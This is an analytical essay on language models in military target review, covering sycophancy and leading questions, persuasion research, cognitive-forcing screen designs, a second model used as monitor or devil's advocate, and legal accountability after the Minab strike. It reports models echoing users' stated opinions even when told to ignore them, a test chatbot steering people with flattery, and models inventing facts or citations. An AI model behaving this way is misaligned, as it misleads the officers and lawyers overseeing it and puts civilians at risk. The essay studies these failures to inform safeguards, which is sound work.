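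*Bullshit & Botshit*, a Wavell Room essay by a Royal Navy medical officer, compares the behavior of language models with that of human subordinates. A staff officer who senses which plan the commander prefers may emphasize the evidence for it. The essay cites the Chilcot Inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq War, which found that leaders presented judgments with unjustified certainty and were not challenged when they should have been. It warns that a commander who expects deference from juniors may come to expect it from the software, which will never object as an awkward but correct corporal might.

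The argument that human staffs already tell commanders what they want to hear doesn't address whether a model does so more often. A model has no career to protect, and a staff can ask it a question without revealing the commander's opinion. It would be harder to get an independent answer from a captain who heard that opinion at the morning briefing. But a commander who types the question personally may reveal the opinion to the model too.

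### "Confirm this is a command post"

In an invented example, the file on a two-story building mentions antennas, a guard and frequent visits by motorcycle couriers, along with a report that a telephone company rents the ground floor. An officer asks a model to "confirm this is a command post". The model replies, accurately, that the antennas, guard and couriers are consistent with a command post, but it omits the telephone company.

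The officer could instead ask what the building might be and which evidence supports each possibility. The telephone company then becomes relevant, because it could explain the antennas and perhaps the guard.

The leading question can distort the answer even if the model has no tendency to please. The word "confirm" directs the model to look for support. Retrieval may add to the problem, because a search for "command post" may miss a report about a lease. A sycophantic model would also treat the officer's belief as the right answer. Better wording would fix the first two problems and reduce the third, but a sycophantic model may still infer the officer's opinion from earlier in the conversation.

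Suppose half the buildings of this type are command posts, and a test team tries both questions on 100 command posts and 100 other buildings.

| Question | Identifies a real command post | Wrongly identifies another building | Chance that an identification is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Confirm this is a command post" | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 56% |
| "What could this building be?" | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80% |

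A "yes" to the leading question barely improves on the 50 percent chance the officer started with. The model does identify more of the real command posts when asked that way, so the leading question could look better in a test that used only real ones. The officer can quickly check by asking the model to confirm, from the same file, that the building is a telephone exchange. If it agrees to that as well, both confirmations are weak evidence.

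### From civilian volunteers to officers

Nobody has published a persuasion experiment of this kind on officers who review targets. The volunteers in these studies mostly argued about politics or answered quiz questions, and they risked losing at most a small payment. The results also apply only to some parts of a targeting system. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) points out that criticisms of one type of military AI don't always apply to another. A finding about long conversations might apply to a chat assistant, but it has little bearing on the yellow boxes that a vision model draws.

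Officers should be harder to persuade because they have training, rules and access to other evidence. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did. Knowledge also gave some protection in the 2026 study, where the AI's lead over people was 5.4 points among listeners who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. That reduction is modest, and many of the volunteers already had political opinions to defend, while an officer who first learns of a building when its file appears may have none.

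The format of a brief should also weaken the effect. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a single 200-word message. A commander reading a one-paragraph brief is more like someone reading that message, but the analyst who wrote the brief might have questioned an assistant for ten minutes first, which is closer to the conversation.

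Time pressure could make AI text less persuasive by preventing prolonged persuasion, or more persuasive by leaving no time to check its claims. The Cove, an Australian Army website, presents a scenario in which an officer has ninety seconds to authorize a strike. The officer consults a lawyer and uses a second radio to question a partner force's intelligence chief. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading one AI message of the length in the 2026 study would take more than a minute, leaving too little time to check 20 claims. The lawyer and the intelligence chief help most if they have seen evidence other than the summary the officer read.

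Pressure from superiors may matter as much as time pressure. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), a former senior military official said that after about two weeks of any conflict, forces work through their prepared targets and commanders demand more. An officer can then approve a well-written target nomination with no explanation beyond the one on the screen, but has to explain the delay to a superior if they reject it.

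Unlike the models in these experiments, a targeting assistant is also meant to inform and has no assigned side. Yet the most persuasive instruction in the 2025 study, to present many facts and much evidence, is close to what a staff would want from a good brief. Once the software has produced a recommendation, a paragraph full of supporting facts could persuade people even though nobody had asked for persuasion.

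Training on user approval could strengthen this effect. In the 2025 study, the researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates. For the open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training on officers' ratings could unintentionally reward persuasion. In the 2026 study, false claims were linked as strongly as true ones to people's sense that they had learned a lot.

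The Pentagon could check for this by comparing officers' ratings with the accuracy of the briefs they rated. Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect their users. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company's chief concern while its models were in use was that it had never validated its model as reliable for compiling target lists.

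## Experiments on designs that make users think again

An officer who lacks the time or motive to question a fluent paragraph may simply accept it. Software designers can change when the paragraph appears, what appears beside it, or what the officer has to do before clicking "approve". Designs that make users think before they see or accept a machine's advice are called cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, which used checklists and rules such as naming a second possible diagnosis long before AI advice existed.

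### Deciding first, waiting and asking for advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement that tasted similar. A simulated AI that was right three times out of four gave suggestions with reasons. Some people saw its advice at once. Under the three designs, others had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

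| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice and reasons at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI did much better still. The three designs did not differ significantly.

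Overall accuracy did not improve with forcing, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases they picked the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time with immediate advice and 67 percent with forcing. If target reviewers behaved the same way and 10 of 100 nominations were wrong, forcing would prevent one or two wrong approvals but lose four or five good targets. A commander who considers a wrong strike at least three times as bad as a missed target should accept that trade.

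Users also found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a headquarters that chose its software by user ratings might reject the safer design.

The benefit depended partly on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who got the whole task right from 2 to 11 percent among those with a high need for cognition and from 3 to 6 percent among those with a low need, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. On the simpler first step, picking the ingredient to replace, both groups improved by about 20 percentage points. Forcing may help a wider range of officers if it asks them something simple, such as "What is this building?"

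Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI advice. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the advice introduced.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether 70 doctors did better when they saw advice from a version of GPT-4 before or after giving their own answers. Doctors scored 75 percent on written cases with ordinary reference tools, 82 percent when they answered before consulting the model, and 85 percent when they saw the model's opinion first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the model's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

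This is weaker evidence against deciding first than it seems. The model alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so following it was usually a good policy, and the trial did not report separately on cases where it was wrong. But answering first did not protect everyone, since in 12 of the cases (8 percent) doctors' scores on those decisions fell after they consulted the model.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the model's opinion shifted toward the doctor's. In a sample of 58 cases, the model listed all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had read them and 3 percent of the time when it had not. This shift sometimes occurred even though the model had been told to disregard them. A targeting system that asks an officer for a first judgment should therefore keep that judgment out of the model's input, because the model's second opinion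 may otherwise just repeat the officer's.

### Partial explanations, questions and warnings

Another approach is to leave the user some of the work. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. They were given a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation. The partial explanation reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with none, but it worked less well than the full one. The advantage of the full explanation makes sense for tasks in which users can check each step on the screen.

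Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. A language model's paragraph about a building may not reduce overreliance if the officer has to search three databases to confirm it.

Software can also pose questions instead of stating conclusions. In a 2023 study by Danry and colleagues, people judged arguments better when the AI framed its assessment as a question than when it explained the assessment or gave no feedback. The wording of the question seems to matter a good deal. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts, some with deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another considered what would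 happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who answered what-if questions, although users considered the what-if questions more helpful. Neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions, and doing both exercises was no better than looking for assumptions alone. In one of the paper's adjusted analyses, the assumptions exercise was associated with less accurate feedback. The study gives more reason to test particular questions before building them into a targeting tool than to choose one now.

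A simple warning did better in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own trial. They had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them toward a poor choice, for example with flattery. A second model monitored the conversation. Without warnings, people followed the steered advice 71.7 percent of the time. A warning at the moment of steering reduced this to 53.7 percent. When people had to type a reply to the warning, the rate was 63.0 percent, which was not clearly better than with no warning.

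With 30 people in each group, that trial is too small to show that typing does harm, but it does not support the common assumption that more effort gives more protection. Participants also rarely reported noticing the manipulation, even in the group that resisted it best, so asking officers whether they feel misled would be a poor way to test whether a warning works.

### A second model that argues against the first

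It is easy to assign a language model the role of devil's advocate, which is to argue against a group's preferred choice. The instructions in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a study of groups choosing among job applicants, tell the model to identify the current favorite, pick a rival and give strong reasons for the rival in no more than 75 words. The model may not invent facts about the candidates.

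In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared four versions of a devil's advocate played by a language model. The advocate challenged either the AI's recommendation or the majority's opinion, and it either took part in the discussion or only posted an objection. They found some evidence that groups relied on the AI more appropriately when the advocate challenged the AI's recommendation, and people did not generally find the work much harder.

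A model that argues against the group's view could also help a junior officer who has doubts. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), junior members of groups with more powerful senior members said the model's objections made them feel less isolated. One reported, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But another thought that if the decision would be the same anyway, it was better to save the energy.

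Research on human groups gives reason for caution about assigned devil's advocates. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, had people discuss a personal injury case with either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of assigned advocate. Sincere dissent stimulated better thinking than any of the assigned kinds. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, studied 201 employees and managers and found that real disagreement within a group did more than a devil's advocate to stop members from looking only for information that supported their favorite option.

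A model ordered to object is an assigned advocate, and officers will soon learn that it objects to everything, so they will learn nothing from the fact that it objected. It can still help by finding evidence the officer can check, such as a lease or a newer photograph. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) examines a possible compromise, in which the model supports a person who actually disagrees by adding counterarguments or mediating.

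### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that software should often withhold its recommendation. The user chooses a hypothesis, such as "this is a barracks", and the software lists the evidence for and against it. Two experiments on this idea had conflicting results. Le and colleagues (2024), in *From Evidence to Decision*, had people judge whether a house's price was low, medium or high. Those who saw evidence for each possibility but no prediction made better decisions and took no longer.

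In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that someone earned more than the median income. The error score below is the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth. Someone who always answered 50 percent would score 0.25.

| What participants saw | Error score (lower is better) | Seconds per decision |
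|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in error could be due to chance, but the evidence clearly took people extra time. Only 57 of the 91 people who had to request the evidence opened it in every round. Le and colleagues showed some evidence by default, which may explain part of the disagreement, and Kornowicz's AI was only slightly better than people working alone. For targeting, the safer lesson is to show contrary evidence by default rather than only on request.

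Intelligence analysts have used a paper version of this method for decades. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks which evidence contradicts which explanation, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. Antennas on a roof, for example, are consistent with both a command post and a telephone exchange, so they give the analyst little reason to prefer either explanation.

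The method did poorly when Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested it in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*. Analysts who had just learned it were better at recognizing useful information than colleagues who used no set method, but their probability judgments were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaging across analysts, cut the error by 61 percent. A headquarters might therefore gain more from having three officers judge a building separately than from having one officer fill in a longer form.

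### Highlighting what the evidence supports

Software can also mark the claims that need attention. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a tool that checks each claim against the data, then shows supporting data in blue and inconsistencies in red. In its first experiment, citations tended to make people rate correct claims as more accurate.

In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Highlighting the facts cited for each answer cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds, but it also made the students more likely to believe wrong answers. The model had chosen the highlights itself, so they did not necessarily show what the answer was based on, and a neat match between question and answer could be mistaken for proof that the answer was right.

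A different weakness of marking doubtful claims is that readers may assume the software has checked everything it left unmarked. *SpanUQ* (2026) points this out about its own method, which scores a model's uncertainty phrase by phrase. Methods that look for inconsistency between repeated answers also miss the worst case, in which a model states the same false claim every time.

### One screen for a target review

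In the following invented case, a database lists a warehouse as a militia weapons store, and a model recommends striking it. The user's screen combines the designs above in four steps.

1. The officer sees yesterday's drone image without the model's label and records a judgment: "Warehouse, 60 percent likely to be military." The model never receives this answer.
2. The sources appear with their dates: the database entry (last updated in 2019), an informant's report of weapons (June 2025), a business listing for a medical supplier (March 2026) and the drone image.
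3. The strongest case that the site is civilian appears: "A medical supplier has used this address since March. Vans in yesterday's image carry its name. No report since June 2025 mentions weapons."
4. The recommendation appears. The officer approves it, rejects it or asks for more evidence, and names the source that mattered most.

The order matters because someone who reads "weapons store" first may see the vans as a disguise, while someone who has just read about the medical supplier will at least want to know when the weapons were last seen.

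| Step | Evidence for it | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Judge first | In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice; Everett and colleagues found no gain in accuracy | Whether it helps target reviewers |
| See dated sources | Kim and colleagues found that sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers | Whether the dates help |
| Read the civilian case | Chiang and colleagues found some benefit from arguing against the AI; Palod and colleagues' volunteers accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw both sides | Showing the objection before the recommendation |
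| See the recommendation last | Le and colleagues got better decisions by withholding it altogether; Kornowicz did not | Revealing it after the other three steps |

No trial has combined all four steps, and their benefits may not add up, since two sets of questions worked no better than one. A fair test would compare the full screen with a version with only the first two steps, which require the fewest resources.

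The second step is perhaps the most useful, as the Minab case suggests, and a date is easy to display. The third step depends on what the software can search. If it could search only the official record, it would find little evidence that a target was civilian, and an officer might take a weak objection as reassurance.

### A thousand targets a day

The doctors who answered before consulting the model took an average of 688 seconds per case, or about 11 minutes. At that pace, reviewing 1,000 targets, roughly the first day's total in Iran, would take 191 hours, or eight hours each for 24 officers. Adding a second, independent reviewer for every target would require 48 officers.

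A large military could manage that, but it would use up much of the saving expected from Maven. The 18th Airborne Corps' whole targeting cell had about 20 people. However, planners choose many first-day targets long before a war, so they can spread those reviews over weeks. The screen fits dynamic targeting less well, because 11 minutes may be longer than a mobile launcher stays in place.

Repetition is probably a bigger threat than the number of hours. At 11 minutes each, an officer would complete about 40 reviews in a day, and the first judgment could easily become a formality, with the officer typing "60 percent" every time. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that researchers have mostly tested these designs within single sessions. Studies of computer security warnings show that people tune them out with repetition,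 although changing their appearance slows this.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strictest designs only where they are likely to change the decision. A headquarters could reserve the full screen for old database entries, buildings near protected sites and cases in which the officer's first judgment differs from the model's. It should also include some targets at random, since a rule for finding doubtful cases will miss some. During exercises, trainers could put known civilian sites in the queue and count how many the officers approve.

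Stricter screens could also lead officers to reject more good advice. Doctors already rejected some in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), in which 46 doctors used a language model with no special safeguards described. They took the model's advice 64 percent of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and resisted it 65 percent of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Judging a screen only by how often officers resist bad advice would be misleading, because a screen that made them reject all advice would score very well.

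### Whether two models trained alike can check each other

A language model would probably also write the civilian case on the screen, and might do some of Central Command's added checks. Suppose the first model mislabels 100 of 1,000 buildings and a second model catches 80 percent of these errors, leaving 20. If the second model repeats 50 of the errors because the two were trained similarly, and catches 80 percent of the rest, 60 remain.

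Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them. Buying the second model from a competitor is therefore worthwhile, though the two models will be less independent than their separate brands suggest.

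Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a competitor's model as the monitor, with Meta's Llama checking OpenAI's GPT-4o. Llama's labels for manipulative messages matched the script 92 percent of the time when the researchers selected it, but only about 80 percent during the experiment. They also warn that a monitor is a second source of persuasion and needs its own audit. A false alarm could lead an officer to abandon a correct judgment.

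Giving the two models different jobs and different evidence may help more than using models from different developers. A model told to look for civilian use will search for leases, opening hours and school timetables, which a model told to look for weapons might never request. The second model should read the original records without the first one's summary, since Everett and colleagues found that a model's answers drift toward an opinion it has just read. If both models have only the 2019 database entry, both will probably classify the warehouse as holding weapons. A much simpler program that looks up the address in a current business directory could find the medical supplier.

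## Legal analysis: who answers for a machine-drafted target package

People sign a target package, whatever software drafts or checks it. The analyst vouches for the facts, for example that a building is a command post and that someone has looked at it recently. The military lawyer gives an opinion on whether an attack would be lawful if those facts are right. The commander answers for the decision to strike.

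US doctrine makes all three responsible for confirming that a target is lawful, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis of the Minab strike. In practice, lawyers depend heavily on the analysts. A lawyer who reviewed the Minab target using the outdated record would not have found the mistake.

### One draft, three signatures

An analyst who writes "couriers arrive every morning" has normally watched the video or read the report. If a model drafts that sentence, the analyst may approve it only because it seems plausible, and the signature will look the same.

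A shared draft can also make the three signatures less independent. Suppose each signer examines the evidence separately and catches half of the factual errors. One error in eight then gets past all three. If the lawyer and the commander instead read only the model's text, and the text gives no sign of those errors, half get through.

Editing the draft makes it harder to say who wrote what. An analyst who rewrites two of ten sentences may later claim that the other eight were the machine's. American courts do not accept that excuse from lawyers, who answer for everything in a brief they sign, including case citations that a chatbot invented. Fortune (2026) quotes an apology that one law firm partner sent to a judge over AI errors. The same rule would suit target packages, but targeting lacks the safeguard of opposing lawyers, who have every reason to look up a doubtful citation. Nobody representing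 the people in a building sees the package before the strike.

### Where the claim about legal justifications came from

Several articles report that Claude drafts the legal justification for strikes, which would mean that a machine also writes the lawyer's part of the package. The earliest version appears to be one sentence in a Guardian article of March 3, 2026, which RUSI's *Iran war heralds era of AI-powered bombing quicker than 'speed of thought'* (2026) lists by its headline. Madan's *AI is actively involved in the war with Iran* reposts the text, in which the reporters wrote that Palantir's system "uses automated reasoning to evaluate legal grounds for a strike". They gave no source and did not say that Claude performs this function.

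Two days later, in *Claude AI has selected over 1,000 targets in the US-Israeli war*, Blake (2026) wrote on the World Socialist Web Site that Claude was producing "automated legal justifications for strikes", and credited the Washington Post. But long extracts from the Post's report, *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic*, mention no legal function. The Decoder separates the Post's claims from the Guardian's and attributes the legal one to the Guardian, so Blake probably merged them.

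As the claim spread, it changed within three weeks from Palantir's system evaluating legal grounds to Claude drafting the justification for every strike. On March 12, the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) listed evaluating the legality of targeting among the reported uses of AI in Iran. On March 24, Livingstone (2026) gave the strongest version in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. The text in Air Force Times described Claude as drafting a legal justification "for each strike", again without a source.

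The evidence for the claim is therefore weak. The Guardian's reporters may have had a source they did not name, but "automated reasoning" could also mean something as simple as comparing coordinates with a no-strike list. Only one of the language-model tools that CSIS describes has a legal function, and it helps decide which intelligence to share with allies. Still, a headquarters could probably use Maven's no-code tool to build a function that drafts legal annotations.

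### Summaries, forms and proportionality

Legal tasks differ greatly in how easily a lawyer can check a model's answer. In an invented example, army trucks and village buses both use a bridge.

A model could summarize the law. Under the usual test, the bridge is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A lawyer can compare that summary with the manual in a minute.

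Filling in the form means copying the coordinates, the distance to the nearest clinic and the estimate of civilian deaths from other records. Ordinary software can check most of these entries. But the box marked "military objective" requires a conclusion, which may change if, for example, army trucks stopped using a bridge last week.

Suppose a strike is expected to kill 12 civilians and delay an armored brigade by six hours. Whether the strike is proportionate depends on whether those deaths would be excessive relative to the military value of the delay. The delay may save a town that is about to fall, or achieve almost nothing if the brigade has no orders to move. The commander should know which, but a model has only the information in its input and could produce a fluent paragraph supporting either conclusion.

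A model can help by listing considerations that a tired lawyer might miss, such as whether the buses run at night. It would be safer for the model to leave the conclusion blank than to draft it, because a lawyer who disagreed with a drafted conclusion would have to argue against it, possibly with a commander waiting.

### Blaming the process or the software

Crootof (2026) argues in the Lawfare article *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the problem at Minab was the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, whether or not it included AI. She doesn't think putting a person in the loop is enough, because people defer to machines and misread confusing screens. But she thinks good design can reduce most of these problems, and that the military already knew how to prevent many mistakes. A review of more than 2,000 incidents attributed half the cases of civilian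 harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. It also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. In her view, the Pentagon then abandoned the policies and staff meant to apply those lessons.

In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, published on the law blog Opinio Juris, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) agree that faulty data came first. They argue that AI turns such data into decisions faster and leaves officers to approve results instead of questioning the intelligence. They value "friction", the delays in which people check facts and raise doubts.

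Both positions blame institutions, but they differ mainly on whether a better process would be enough. Crootof thinks the military can design one that uses AI responsibly, while Woodcock and Dorsey fear that AI will change what officers regard as a normal amount of checking. Bloomberg's report that staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence gives that fear some support. But nobody has measured whether AI made bad targets more common. In 1999, long before chat assistants, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map.

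Just Security suggests that Maven may have "laundered" the old classification by making it look like the result of fresh analysis. A language model could easily do this. From a database entry containing only a code for "naval facility" and a date, it could write a paragraph about the building's role in coastal defense. The paragraph would add no evidence, but it would look as if somebody had studied the site.

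### A reasonable belief in a false paragraph

Commanders are legally judged by what they knew or should have known at the time, not by what investigators discover later. The best-known precedent is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered widespread destruction in northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg cleared him of that charge in 1948 because he could honestly have judged the destruction necessary on the information he had. The United States similarly accepts an attack based on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful.

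A persuasive false text makes a sincere mistake more likely, and it can make the mistake look more reasonable afterward because the investigator reads the same text. Suppose two officers approve strikes on the same clinic. One saw only a 2017 label, "militia office". The other read three paragraphs about couriers, antennas and night deliveries, which a model had written from that label and some ambiguous video. The second officer appears more careful, although the evidence was hardly better. If the stated reasons did not produce the model's recommendation, the investigator also gets a false account of why the software chose the clinic.

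Woodcock and Dorsey worry that the standard of reasonableness will shift. If most commanders approve recommendations within minutes, an officer who does so will look normal, and courts may come to regard more civilian deaths as reasonable mistakes.

Article 57 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions already requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not joined that treaty, but Just Security describes this duty as binding customary law. A well-written recommendation still has to be verified, and a commander who knows that models invent facts has little excuse for relying on fluency. If doubt remains about a place that civilians normally use, such as a school, the law presumes that it is civilian.

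This reply is right about the rule, but what is "feasible" depends on time and resources. A staff can hardly claim that it had no time to check the date on a fixed building it has had on file for years, though the claim is more believable for a mobile launcher that may leave in five minutes. Militaries can do much of the checking in advance. Lawfare notes that the US studies patterns of life and prepares no-strike lists before an attack. A headquarters that chooses to strike 1,000 targets in a day has created much of its own time pressure, so that pressure should not reduce the checking the law requires.

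### Liability of officers, analysts and vendors

In *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) consider whether the strike violated humanitarian law. They discuss American accountability separately in *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (2026). The distinction between violation and accountability matters for machine-drafted packages because a state can violate the law without any one person committing a crime.

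*When Intelligence Fails* treats inadequate verification as a violation in itself, apart from the missile strike on a school. But it says a war crime requires intent and knowledge, so carelessness with an old database would not qualify. The UN mission applied a lower threshold, finding that the United States had acted despite knowing of a substantial risk. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's reasoning, and even Rona thinks the mission could have made a better case. The outcome of this disagreement could determine how the law treats an officer who knows that a model's drafts often contain errors and approves them unread.

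*When Intelligence Fails* considers dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the US military code a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and negligently or deliberately failed to perform it. They would not need to prove intent to hit a school. But Article 92 covers only people in uniform, not the Defense Intelligence Agency's many civilian analysts.

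The charge also depends on how clearly someone has defined the duty. An order to open every cited source before approving a package would give prosecutors something specific to prove. An instruction to "review" the model's output would leave them arguing about what counts as a review. Clear orders also protect officers, who could show that they followed them.

A lawyer who approves an invented rule has failed at their own job. If the rule is right but the facts are false, whoever vouched for the facts bears more of the blame, unless the lawyer had reason to doubt them. Air Force Times quoted retired Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, formerly Central Command's intelligence director, as saying that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible".

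Palantir similarly says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. This position is convenient for the company but mostly correct about the decision to strike. It doesn't settle who is responsible if the software omits a warning or attaches the wrong document.

Crootof writes that military contractors do not bear product liability for defects, which leaves future contracts as their main incentive to build reliable tools. In the United States, part of this protection comes from a 1988 Supreme Court case, *Boyle v. United Technologies*. The ruling can shield a contractor that met the government's specifications, but only if the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A vendor that measured a high rate of invented facts in its model's output and did not tell the government might therefore lose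 that defense. Families in Minab would still face other obstacles in an American court. Crootof argues for a system that compensates civilians for wartime accidents without requiring proof of a crime.

### Rules on human judgment and validation

The main US policy on autonomy covers weapons, and it is doubtful whether it applies to written recommendations. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out possible targets to an operator or rank selected targets. Maven does similar things, but a program that drafts a document for a commander would not normally count as part of a weapon system. The case for including such software is stronger when it connects directly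 to a weapon, as in Palantir's example of a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer.

The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that he also asked about targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances* still listed the 2023 version in August.

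Users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's office chatbot portal, reportedly received a more direct rule. Raw Story's *Explosive leak reveals shocking new use of AI in Trump's Pentagon* reports that a list of dos and don'ts issued at launch barred staff from using the tool for decisions on targeting, threat evaluation or attribution "without human validation". The account rests on one anonymous Pentagon source, who spoke to the journalist Jessica Burbank, and the headline makes a restriction sound like a new targeting program. But the source pointed out a real weakness in the rule, since someone could satisfy it by reading the answer and agreeing with it. A useful rule would specify who must check what, against which records. It is unclear whether Maven's users received any comparable restriction.

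The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision-support systems. More than 50 countries have endorsed it. It calls for methods and documentation that defense personnel can audit, and for training that helps users avoid automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, so its influence depends on what each country writes into its own orders.

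Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Voice of America reported that month that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The written statements released after the talks did not include the agreement. Even if both countries keep to it, an officer who approves a model's paragraph after ten seconds would meet the requirement for human involvement.

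### Records an investigator would need

The United States has a duty to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. Six UN human rights experts raised that duty over Minab in a letter of July 20, 2026, published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026). Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, warns that the law is poorly suited to giving the public quick clarity after civilians die. Much depends on what the commander knew, which outsiders usually cannot see. When a model has helped write the target package, investigators need more than the final file.

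| Record | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Prompts, standing instructions and earlier conversation | Did someone ask a leading question? |
| Retrieved passages, with their dates | Did the model misreport the evidence, or was the evidence wrong? |
| A list of the documents the search covered | Did the search miss a report that the building was a school? |
| Model version and settings | Which model wrote the text, and can testers run it again? |
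| Written reasoning and database queries | What did an agent look up, and what did it skip? |
| Every draft, with the editors' names | Who or what changed "possible" to "confirmed"? |
| Screens as the reviewers saw them | Was the warning or the date visible? |
| Times of opening sources and approving | Did anyone have time to read them? |

Public accounts conflict even on which model US forces used at the start of the Iran campaign. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that Grok generated 2,000 of about 5,000 targets that US forces engaged within 96 hours. CSIS, writing later in the spring, says that Anthropic had supplied Maven's language models up to that point. A version number saved with a target package would show which model was used for it.

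The military also has to preserve the model, or investigators cannot rerun the prompt with altered facts, as in the test of the compound beside the base. Because Maven has dropped Claude, someone would have to keep the retired version running on a classified network, and the contract would have to allow it.

Saving a system's data but not what its screen displayed leaves the record incomplete, as the Vincennes case shows. Investigators had the ship's recorded data, but accounts still differ on how its combat system labeled the airliner. Crootof writes that the system showed the icon of an Iranian fighter, while Kahn and colleagues write that it correctly identified the airliner as a civilian aircraft.

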